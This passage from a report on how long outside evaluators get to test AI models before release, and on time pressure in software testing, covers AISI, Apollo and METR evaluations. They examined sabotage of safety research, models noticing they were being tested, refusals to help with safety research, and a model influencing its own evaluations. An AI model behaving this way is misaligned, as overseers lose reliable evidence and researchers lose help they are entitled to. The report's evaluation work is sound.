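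Two months later, AISI had eight days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when a developer used it internally, and found no sabotage. By then, AISI had built a test setup whose records the models struggled to tell apart from those of real coding sessions, at least on harmless tasks. Anthropic reports that AISI tested only a limited set of scenarios and no other routes to risk, and that the models' awareness of being tested still complicated the results.

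CAISI used its one week with Opus 4.5 to examine biological threats, including whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and new ideas for causing harm. Anthropic mentions "at least 2–3 days" of adversarial testing within that week, so a reader who sees only the one-week figure could easily assume twice as much.

### Claude Opus 4.6: three working days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. AISI again tested whether an early version would sabotage safety research, this time in three working days. If AISI's eight days of testing Opus 4.5 were calendar days, they included six working days, so its testing time halved.

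Three days of testing were enough to produce useful comparisons. AISI found no sabotage, and Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, down from 60% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, even though it was better at recognising tests. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed representative of the final model.

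The limits are similar to those for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI also tested a limited number of scenarios and no risks other than sabotage of safety research.

Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on the following Monday. The period from that Monday to the release contained only eight working days, and miclchen reports that Apollo's testing window was shorter than that. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic published, Apollo said that its testing should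 not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

AISI produced more in its three days, probably because it already had more realistic scenarios, though its question was also narrower. The model's outputs mentioned testing far less often in AISI's scenarios than in Apollo's, which also suggests that much of the difference came from the tests themselves.

CAISI had a week to examine the model's hacking abilities. It ran hundreds of cyber challenges and had the model help experts with real tasks, uncovering several previously unknown software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, these analyses used tens of millions of tokens. AISI now allows more than that for a single run of its simulated network attack, so CAISI may not have fully measured the model's ability to carry out long attacks.

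### Press reports on testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators just days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers also said the company was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing models that were nearly final.

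OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, since automation does shorten many tests. But it shortens expert work much less, and the newspaper's sources were complaining about rigour as well as speed. Four months after the report, METR had three weeks with GPT-5, so testing time did not shrink to days for every evaluator.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers also said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped how much they could use it, so they quickly reached the limit and could not run large evaluations in the time available.

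Such a cap can matter more than the length of the window. Suppose an outside evaluator tests the airline's refund assistant in two-hour sessions. If it runs 50 sessions at once for a full week, it can complete 4,200, and if none fails, it can bound the failure rate at about 1 in 1,400. If the developer allows only ten at once, the evaluator can complete 840 sessions in a week and bound the rate at only 1 in 280. It would need five weeks to match the first result, so a developer can advertise a longer window while giving evaluators less evidence.

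Evaluators also need access to the version being released. After AISI found a problem with the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly run the tests needed to verify this. The time AISI had spent testing earlier configurations could not show whether the released safeguards worked.

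### What the public record leaves out

The table includes only evaluations with a published duration. Many evaluations have none, so the table may not be representative, and the direction of any bias is unclear. Developers may be more willing to publicize long testing periods, while evaluators have an incentive to mention short ones because they limit the findings. The table also omits models that outsiders could not test before release, such as several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR evaluated without the companies' involvement.

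Evaluators are not entirely free to describe their working conditions. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and says OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Brundage and colleagues observe that access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators who want to test a company's next model also have a reason not to complain loudly about the current one. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' good side because access is voluntary.

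Dates are also only one part of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. These help an outside evaluator a lot, but the list doesn't include the number of days available for testing.

The table stops at April 2026, so it doesn't show how long evaluators had with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. For models like these, "days before release" can also be ambiguous. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to its paying ChatGPT users over the following days, so an evaluator could count the days to either release.

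The largest omission is the developer's own testing, which starts earlier and covers more. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training. Its automated behaviour audit consisted of about 2,400 investigations. In a separate exercise, it launched about 50 rounds of 20 automated auditors, with each round following up on the last. For Opus 4.5, it ran a trial in which biology experts had four days to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, with or without the model's help. Anthropic ran this trial on an earlier version of the model because such trials take longer than automated tests.

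These numbers measure the volume of testing, not how long it took. Internal teams can be short of time too. Anthropic says its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate the model and to analyse the results "under time pressure". The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use that role to influence its own tests, but doesn't believe this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

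### Have testing windows become shorter?

The fall from seven months for GPT-4 to three days for Opus 4.6 is the most dramatic comparison in the table and probably the least fair. OpenAI's figure covers a whole programme in which individual experts probed GPT-4 by hand, counted from the day recruiting began. AISI's figure covers one organisation running prepared tests on one question. A figure for the whole GPT-5 programme would also be longer than METR's three weeks. It would include Microsoft's testers, who spent several weeks attacking successive checkpoints with more than 70 experts. (Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so this was not independent testing.)

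METR's testing time with OpenAI's models grew for most of a year, then fell a little. It spent six days on o1-preview in September 2024, seven days on GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and then two to three weeks on o3 and o4-mini, three weeks on GPT-5, and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5, and three working days with Opus 4.6.

Testing windows probably shrank after GPT-4, as both the Financial Times's sources and the published dates suggest, but the decline during 2025 was neither steady nor universal. The evidence that windows shrank again in 2026 is suggestive but thin, consisting mainly of AISI's three-day window and what testers told Axios. The evidence that windows are short is much stronger. Among the evaluations since the start of 2025 that have both a first-access date and a release date, only METR's access to GPT-5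 reached the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and METR did not spend all of that time testing.

A shorter window may also be reasonable when a new model is similar to one that evaluators already understand. METR had concluded from its work on GPT-5 that further incremental development was unlikely to create serious risks of automated AI research or rogue replication. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore mainly had to check that the model was an incremental improvement. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and found no changes in the model's design or training incentives that would undermine its earlier conclusion. Anthropic's safety policy similarly required a comprehensive assessment only for a "notably more capable" model, meaning one with at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power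 with better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 did not meet this threshold.

This reasoning depends on the old tests still working, but some no longer worked on Opus 4.6. Apollo could not get much evidence from its existing experiments because the model kept recognising them. Anthropic reported that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber evaluations, scoring too close to the maximum for them to track further progress. Both organisations therefore need new tests for the next evaluation, as well as time to run them. METR similarly expected that extending its GPT-5 approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

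## Why does testing lose time when a deadline approaches?

Testing loses time mainly because it comes last. When earlier work runs late and the release date stays the same, less time is left for testing. Companies often keep the date because a competitor may release first and because the harm from a delay is much easier to see than the harm a test prevented.

### The arithmetic of an overrun

Suppose the airline allows 24 weeks for its refund assistant, 18 for building and 6 for testing. Building takes 20% longer than planned, which is 3.6 extra weeks. If the release date holds, testing gets 2.4 weeks instead of 6, a loss of 60%. In general:

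share of testing lost = overrun rate × building time ÷ testing time

Here that is 0.2 × 18 ÷ 6 = 0.6. An overrun of one third would leave no testing time. Short testing phases are especially easy to lose. If an external evaluator has a two-week window after 20 weeks of other work, a 10% overrun in that work removes the whole window.

Shortening the test period can reduce the useful work by an even larger proportion than the time. The airline's 120-hour test run takes five days, and each fix with a full retest adds another seven. Six weeks leave room for five rounds of fixing and retesting, but 2.4 weeks leave room for only one. If the retest reveals a second fault, the airline has to delay the release or skip part of the next retest.

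The formula assumes that testing starts only after building is finished, and that nobody drops features to save time. A team that tests throughout the project loses less testing time.

### Optimistic estimates

People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. It can happen because each task looks safe on its own. If a project has ten independent tasks and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

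Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and concluded that estimation errors usually cause the time pressure in software projects. They cite research in which 60–80% of projects ran late. In a study of failed projects, 81% had been underestimated, and the delivery date had affected the development process in 93%. (These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how common the same problems are in successful projects.)

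The review lists several reasons for bad estimates. Teams often lack records of similar projects, which is probably a bigger problem for a company building its first AI agent than for one building its tenth website. Customers change their requirements, and staff take unplanned leave. Managers may also fail to defend a cautious estimate against a business deadline that someone else set.

Some estimates are wrong because people choose them to please others. Software engineers at one company admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what managers and the customer wanted. Better records would help a team that is honestly too optimistic, but they wouldn't do much to correct estimates made this way.

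Rushed building also makes testing take longer. Kuutila and colleagues describe research showing that delays typically appear in testing, because software that enters it with too many defects gets stuck there. The airline may therefore need more than the six weeks of testing it originally planned, but it now has only 2.4 weeks.

### Visible delays and invisible benefits

When a project overruns, the company can delay the release or shorten testing. Shortening testing can look like the better choice because the drawbacks of a delay are obvious and nobody sees the failures that testing prevents.

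Suppose one more week of testing would cost the airline $50,000 in delayed savings and has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would cost $2 million. On average the week saves $100,000, twice what it costs. But 19 times out of 20 the testing finds no such fault, and the manager who asked for it has caused a delay with no visible benefit. A manager who skips the week will probably face no consequences.

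People who take a risky shortcut may also have moved on by the time it causes a failure. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, describes developers who were running late on software for a new factory. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, when their own role would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

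Pay and promotion can make this worse. In StickyMinds' *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality*, a developer complains that managers criticised programmers for spending too much time on testing, while nobody "ever got a bad review for shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software". That is one person's experience, but Kuutila and colleagues also describe a company where people got ahead through highly visible work and last-minute heroics, which careful testing rarely involves.

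### Austin's model of shortcuts

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School built a formal model of this conflict in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). Basten, Müller and colleagues described it in *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (2021) as a game between two developers who compete for their manager's favour.

Each developer has a probability p of getting an unrealistic deadline. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work. One with an unrealistic deadline can either report a delay and do good work, or take a shortcut and deliver on time. Skipping some tests would be a natural example of a shortcut. Neither developer knows the other's deadline, and the manager can't detect shortcuts.

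The model has two kinds of penalty:

- A developer who reports a delay while the other delivers on time looks bad and pays a career penalty, C.
- Shortcuts hurt the company's image, so both developers pay a quality penalty. It is Q₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and Q₂ if both do.

The model assumes that C is larger than Q₂, and Q₂ larger than Q₁. Now suppose you are a developer with an unrealistic deadline, and you expect your colleague to report delays honestly. Your colleague has a realistic deadline with probability 1 − p, so reporting your own delay costs you (1 − p) × C on average. A shortcut costs you Q₁. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

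p ≥ 1 − Q₁/C

With C = 4 and Q₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, you lose 2.4 on average by reporting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut, so you take the shortcut. If 90% are unrealistic, you lose only 0.4 on average by reporting a delay, because your colleague is probably late too.

Austin therefore advises setting deadlines so aggressively that people regularly miss them. Missing one then carries little stigma, so nobody needs to hide a delay by taking a shortcut. According to INFORMS, Austin recommends that managers add time to the best estimate to get a date for planning, and subtract time from it to get a deadline for the developers. Adding slack to the developers' deadlines can backfire. In the example, reducing the share of unrealistic deadlines from 60% to 40% would take the team below the threshold, and under the model, shortcuts would rise from none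 to 40% of all tasks.

The prediction also depends on whether developers trust each other. If you expect your colleague to take shortcuts, your best choice is to take them too, whatever the value of p. Austin assumes that above the threshold, developers will settle on honesty because it leaves both better off.

Basten and colleagues ran the first experimental tests of the model, using the penalties above and Q₂ = 3. In the first study, 48 students chose between the two options for money. In the second, 124 students also did small web-programming tasks. The last two columns show how often the students took shortcuts.

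| Study | Unrealistic deadlines (p) | Predicted shortcuts, all deadlines | Actual shortcuts, unrealistic deadlines only | Actual shortcuts, all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 0% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 0% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 0% | 45% | 24% |
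| Programming | 70% | 0% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 0% | 40% | 36% |

Students facing an unrealistic deadline were less likely to take a shortcut when such deadlines were common. Basten and colleagues take this as support for the model, though shortcuts never disappeared at the predicted threshold. But a manager presumably cares about the total number of shortcuts. In the programming study, that total rose from 92 to 127 as the share of unrealistic deadlines went from 40% to 90%, because students had twice as many chances to take a shortcut.

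So the experiments give little reason to try Austin's advice on a team testing an AI system. Basten and colleagues acknowledge that a 90% rate of unrealistic deadlines may be unworkable. The advice also requires a manager who really doesn't mind when people miss deadlines, which is hard to believe when the company has announced the release date to its customers. Austin's idea of separating planning dates from targets looks more useful, because a manager can adopt it without making the targets impossible.

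### What AI practitioners report

Researchers have interviewed many people who evaluate AI systems inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Most studies used interviews, averaging 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, averaging about 200.

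More than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners frequently had to fit their evaluations into schedules set by model developers or product teams. In studies from 2024 and 2025, participants said that unreasonable time limits often kept them from going beyond superficial checks for bias. Leadership often resisted calls for work that would delay a launch. Some teams tried to bring in outside experts to help evaluate a model, but failed because the budget was too small and the experts' timetable didn't match the project's. Startups had more trouble than large companies, partly because they were struggling to survive.

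In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) asked 26 practitioners how they balance fairness against deadlines and other goals. A few said fairness came first and they would extend a deadline to check it. Others negotiated, for example by delivering on time and telling the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. Most left fairness out of the decision. One participant called fairness "the last priority" and said the deadline came first.

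Deadlines came up less often when the same researchers asked what made fairness difficult to identify and apply. Twelve participants named problems with data, and only one named lack of time. Perhaps people think of deadlines mainly when an interviewer mentions them, or a team that never planned to test for fairness doesn't notice that it has no time for it. Either way, an extra month would not guarantee that these teams did more fairness testing.

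Fairness tests may also be easier to drop than other tests. Customers soon notice if a refund assistant pays the wrong amount, but they can't easily tell whether it treats some groups worse than others. The interviews are good evidence that deadlines crowd out some kinds of evaluation, but they don't measure how many days of robustness or safety testing companies lose. Only two of the 161 studies in the review used controlled experiments.

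### Competition between developers

Managers who value testing may still worry that a rival will use the extra weeks to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

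A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less safe, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

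s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the five teams' enmity falls to 0.5, it drops to 60%. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more to the result than skipping precautions.

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67% if each knows only its own or both know each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

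Armstrong and colleagues list several things they left out of their model, including varying levels of enmity between teams and uncertainty about how safe an AI is. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators. In it, precautions only slow a team down, whereas real testing can save time by catching a fault early. It also assumes that the first team takes the whole prize, which doesn't fit most commercial software. An airline that launches its assistant two weeks after a competitor loses very little. The model is more relevant to companies that believe the first very powerful AI will bring a lasting advantage.

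*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs would take 69 months if they followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because the 18 months come from a published scenario and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that speed.

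Gan then estimates how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for commercial leadership and how much from each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates. If racing at full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44% to 69% of the extra danger, depending on the method of calculation. If the chance is 75%, it accounts for 65% to more than 90%. Gan holds safety effort fixed in these calculations, so the model explains why labs might hurry but not how they would divide the remaining time between building and testing.

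A lab that slows down alone makes everyone only slightly safer, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the labs race just as fast under the accord because the reward for getting ahead stays the same.

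### Why external evaluators accept short windows

External evaluators can't force a company to give them more time. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, argued to Axios that short testing windows, limited connections to the models and the high cost of benchmarks are all "downstream" of voluntary access. If a company offers one week and the evaluator asks for four, the company can refuse and release the model without that evaluator's tests. A week of testing is better than none, and an evaluator who accepts it may also get to test the next model.

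Governments can be in a similar position. The Next Web reported in 2026 that five AI companies were letting the US government test their models before release, but that the arrangement was voluntary and had no legal basis. A member of SecureBio, commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, wanted the US government to require this kind of access, and supposed that without a requirement it was up to each lab to arrange testing.

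Chan's argument explains why companies can give outside evaluators little time, but not why they would want to. METR's access to GPT-5 was also voluntary, and METR had three weeks. Some companies evidently value a thorough outside evaluation enough to make time for one, at least for some models.

### Liability, reputation and customers

Liability can change the calculation by making the company pay for the failures it causes. In the earlier example, an extra week of testing costs $50,000 and prevents an average of $100,000 in losses. If 90% of those losses fall on customers, the airline itself saves only $10,000, so it has a financial reason to skip the week. If customers can recover their losses from the airline, the extra week saves the airline more than it costs. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar incentive in its model of an AI race, where developers who ignore safety move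 faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains.

Reputation also gives companies a reason to test, although the benefit may come long after the release. Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners persuade their leaders to fund responsible AI work by pointing to customer trust, the company's brand and future legal risks. Regulation is a particularly strong argument in companies with established legal and compliance departments. According to several studies, however, arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial compliance or work done mainly for publicity.

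Customers have more immediate influence when they ask for something specific. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers showed they wanted it. A participant told Boufaied and colleagues that product features would take priority over fairness unless fairness was an explicit product requirement. A customer who demands evidence of a particular failure rate therefore gives the testing team a much stronger case for keeping its six weeks than one who just asks for a reliable product.

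## How does time pressure change what gets tested?

Teams short of time usually test fewer things, and their software tends to have more defects. They also tend to find more faults per hour, so coverage can fall proportionally less than testing time. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from conventional software, and only some of it is likely to apply to AI.

### Pressure and software quality

In most of the high-quality studies that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed, people under time pressure worked faster but produced lower-quality work, which usually meant more defects or less satisfied customers. Nine studies linked pressure to lower quality and three linked it to higher quality. Two of those three results were indistinguishable from chance, and the third was a simple correlation that didn't account for other differences between projects.

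The evidence is weaker than nine to three suggests, because the reviewers counted results regardless of statistical significance. One result on the majority side had a p-value of 0.4, meaning that if pressure had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 40% of the time. Hale and colleagues compared expedited projects with ordinary ones at a single company and found no significant rise in defects (p = 0.4).

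In Cataldo's study of software projects with teams in different locations, going from the lowest to the highest level of pressure raised the expected number of defects by 47.1%. But Cataldo measured pressure by how many tasks people worked on at the same time, so some of the extra defects may come from switching between tasks, which can happen without a tight deadline. Cataldo and Herbsleb found a much smaller effect in a project with 1,195 features. Each additional week of work on a feature was associated with a 0.8% lower likelihood that it would fail when developers combined it with the rest.

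Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work. If so, a company could make up for a shorter testing phase by adding testers.

### An experiment with a two-hour limit

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, had 130 students on a software testing course in Finland look for defects in a text editor. In the first year, 79 students had two hours to test a set of features. The next year, 51 students tested the same features for as long as they needed, an average of 9.87 hours. The researchers had planted 24 defects in those features, and the editor also had some real ones.

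Students with the two-hour limit each found an average of 7.58 defects, or 14% of the known defects, while students without a limit found 11.28, or 21%. The students with the limit found many more defects per hour, 3.79 compared with 1.14.

The students had all worked alone, so the researchers estimated what groups would find by drawing random groups from the individual results 10,000 times and counting the different defects in each. Five rushed students used ten hours in total, about as long as one unhurried student, and found 71% more defects. Two rushed students found slightly more defects than one unhurried student and used 59% less time in total.

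| Testers | Total hours | Different defects found | Share of reports that were valid and new | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, no limit | 9.9 | 11.3 | 73% | 32% |
| One, two-hour limit | 2 | 7.6 | 82% | 24% |
| Two, two-hour limit | 4 | 12.1 | 65% | 33% |
| Five, two-hour limit | 10 | 19.3 | 42% | 38% |
| Two, no limit | 19.7 | 17.0 | 55% | 39% |
| Ten, two-hour limit | 20 | 25.8 | 28% | 35% |

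The fourth column shows the main drawback. Five rushed testers file about 46 reports, of which 19 describe different defects, 19 are duplicates and 8 are invalid. One unhurried tester files about 15 reports, 4 of them invalid. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, checking adds 11.5 hours for the five rushed testers and less than four hours for the unhurried one. Including that time, the group finds about 0.9 defects per hour and the single tester about 0.8, so the group loses most of its advantage in efficiency. It still finds more defects and finishes sooner.

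The combined score in the last column balances the share of known defects found, E, against the share of reports that were valid and new, V:

F = 2 × E × V ÷ (E + V)

For the five rushed testers, E is 36% and V is 42%, so F is 38%. That is the highest score for any number of rushed testers if handling a duplicate takes as much effort as handling an invalid report. If the company can filter out duplicates without effort, the best number rises to 17.

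The experiment doesn't show that pressure itself made the students more efficient. Mäntylä and Itkonen suggest that five people notice different things, that one person stops seeing defects after hours with the same features, and that the unhurried students may not have known when to stop. Conditions also differed between the two years, with the rushed students working in a supervised classroom and the others working on their own and reporting their own hours. All the students tested a familiar kind of program. With less familiar software, the rushed students would probably have spent more of their two hours learning how it worked.

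Other experiments have had mixed results. Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, studied students who reviewed requirements and wrote test cases. Pressure made the students more efficient at both tasks without significantly reducing the number of defects they found or the quality of their test cases. But in an experiment by Topi and colleagues, people writing database queries didn't get any faster under pressure and produced fewer correct ones. Mäntylä and Itkonen explain this by distinguishing searching from problem solving. A tester can search a program faster by being less thorough, but someone working out a correct query can't speed up in the same way.

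### What people leave out

Reviews are among the first things teams cut under time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues describe a survey of 226 people at software companies in which 75% mentioned time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, making it the most common one. In other research they cite, developers cut back on unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and stopped working in pairs as the release date approached. Communication between developers and testers also declined. In six of eight failed projects, an overly aggressive delivery date led the team to skip quality assurance.

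Time pressure can also change what people focus on. Fehrenbacher and Smith studied people choosing software to buy, much as the airline might choose a supplier for its assistant. Those under time pressure concentrated on high-level topics and spent less effort on details. They searched for information best when they were under pressure and also had to explain their choice in writing. A manager with little time might therefore ask testers to write down why they chose each test, which takes much less time than another week of testing.

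It would be especially worrying if rushed testers stuck to tests they expected the system to pass. Salman, Turhan and colleagues call this confirmation bias in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, and measure it by comparing the number of tests that agree with the specification with the number that go against it. For the refund assistant, a confirming test would cancel an eligible ticket and expect a refund, while a disconfirming test would request a refund for a flight that doesn't exist. Testers already favour confirming tests. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite research in which people were four times more likely to write them.

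Time pressure seems to worsen confirmation bias in some jobs, including criminal investigation. But an experiment by Salman and colleagues found no significant increase among software testers, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on the same bias in pathology. So pressure may reduce the number of tests without making the choice of tests more biased. Having a language model write the tests would save time, but it may not make that choice less biased. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence of the same bias in ChatGPT-4, a much older model than those now available.

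### Firefox's move to six-week releases

The web browser Firefox provides an unusually detailed record of what a team stops testing when it releases more often. Until version 4.0 in March 2011, its developer, Mozilla, released a major version about once a year. It then switched to every six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome.

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 test cases from 2006 to 2012. The runs covered five major versions released on a traditional schedule and nine released on a rapid one. Roughly 90% of the test cases were manual. In one, the tester had to visit two websites, press the Back button twice, then press Forward twice. The researchers also interviewed a Mozilla test engineer by email.

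| | Traditional releases | Rapid releases |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per major version | 35,000–50,000 for most | Usually under 9,000 |
| Different test cases per major version | Up to almost 1,100 | 270 at first, later about 100 |
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Operating systems per major version | 12–17 | 9 for most |
| Runs in US English | 91% | 99% |
| People who ran tests, all versions together | 6,010 | 105 |

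Testers ran about 71% of the 1,547 test cases on Firefox 4 and only about 6% on Firefox 12. The engineer said the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on areas prone to failure (such as the Flash plugin), recent serious faults, and risky new features. The team gave less attention to support for older technology. The engineer considered the narrow scope a great strength because testers could examine a few areas in depth.

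The evidence for greater depth is weaker than the evidence for narrower scope. The number of test runs per day more than doubled, but this increase disappeared when the researchers controlled for the length of the release cycle and gradual changes in the project. The claim of greater depth therefore rests partly on one engineer's account. The operating system data partly support it. Testers used to run far more tests on some systems than on others, and after the switch they divided their runs about equally. But they also spread the systems over successive trial versions, for example testing one on Windows 7 and the next on Windows XP, so no single trial version was tested on every system.

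Coverage also fell by less than the table suggests. The database mainly recorded manual tests, and Mozilla automated many of its basic tests when it switched to rapid releases. According to the engineer, Mozilla automated all its tests of other languages and covered more languages than before. The engineer couldn't say how much the automated tests covered overall.

Mozilla had relied heavily on volunteers, and many of them left. The totals of 6,010 and 105 exaggerate the loss because the traditional releases span a much longer period, but the median number of testers per day also fell, from 1.67 to 1. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors to keep up. The engineer saw the smaller community as the weakest point of rapid releases. It represented ordinary users less well, so Mozilla often heard about problems only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta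 testers".

Firefox 10 was an exception, with more test runs than the other rapid-release versions. Mozilla intended to support it for 54 weeks so that companies could standardise on one version. Mozilla was evidently still willing to test a version extensively if customers would depend on it for longer.

### Crashes and bugs after the switch

Firefox didn't become obviously worse despite the narrower testing. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared two traditional major versions with the first five rapid ones. After adjusting for cycle length, they found no significant difference in daily crashes or in the number of bugs reported after release. However, when a rapid version crashed, it did so significantly sooner after the user opened it.

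Under its rapid release model, Mozilla fixed bugs in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but it fixed a smaller share of them during the testing period. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) describes later research which found that completed fixes reached users no sooner than under the old model.

These results are only mildly reassuring. Seven major versions are too few to rule out a moderate increase in bugs. Khomh and colleagues also counted only bugs connected to crashes, so their data may leave out faults such as a page displaying wrongly on an old system, which testers are likely to miss when they spend less time on legacy support.

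Kula, Rastogi and colleagues (2019), in *Releasing Fast and Slow*, studied the bank ING and found that rapidly released software tended to have higher test coverage than the rest. The thesis version reports 611 teams at ING and uses two years of data about their code. Teams with good automated tests are also better able to release often, so the result doesn't mean that a shorter cycle improves coverage. Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, examined 420 open-source projects that already released quickly, with a median of ten days between releases. The length of the cycle made no significant difference to how fast developers fixed bugs or what share they fixed.

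A short cycle is also different from a deadline that cuts planned testing. At Mozilla, a feature that wasn't ready could wait for the next version, six weeks later. Each version also went through several six-week stages, reaching about 100,000 people in the first, a million in the next and ten million in the one before release. The airline's refund assistant was scheduled for six weeks of testing and lost more than half of that time to an overrun. Firefox's record is a better guide to how a team chooses tests for a short cycle than to what happens when a team loses planned testing time.

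### Which results apply to AI

The most transferable result is probably that several people find more faults than one person does in the same total time. Testers who talk to a refund assistant are searching for faults, much as the students did with the text editor, and each tester will think of different requests.

Duplicate reports may even be more useful for AI. A language model may fail only some of the time, so a second report helps show how often the fault occurs. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong amount on one in five attempts at a particular request. A tester who tries it once has an 80% chance of missing the fault. If five testers try it once each, the chance that they all miss it is about 33%.

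Splitting the time among several people is less promising for work that resembles problem solving. An expert who spends a week developing an attack builds on what the model did earlier in the week, while five experts with a day each may all get through the easy part and then run out of time. The same is true of elicitation, which takes several rounds. A company could reasonably give many people two hours each to look for ordinary mistakes and give its few specialists long, uninterrupted periods.

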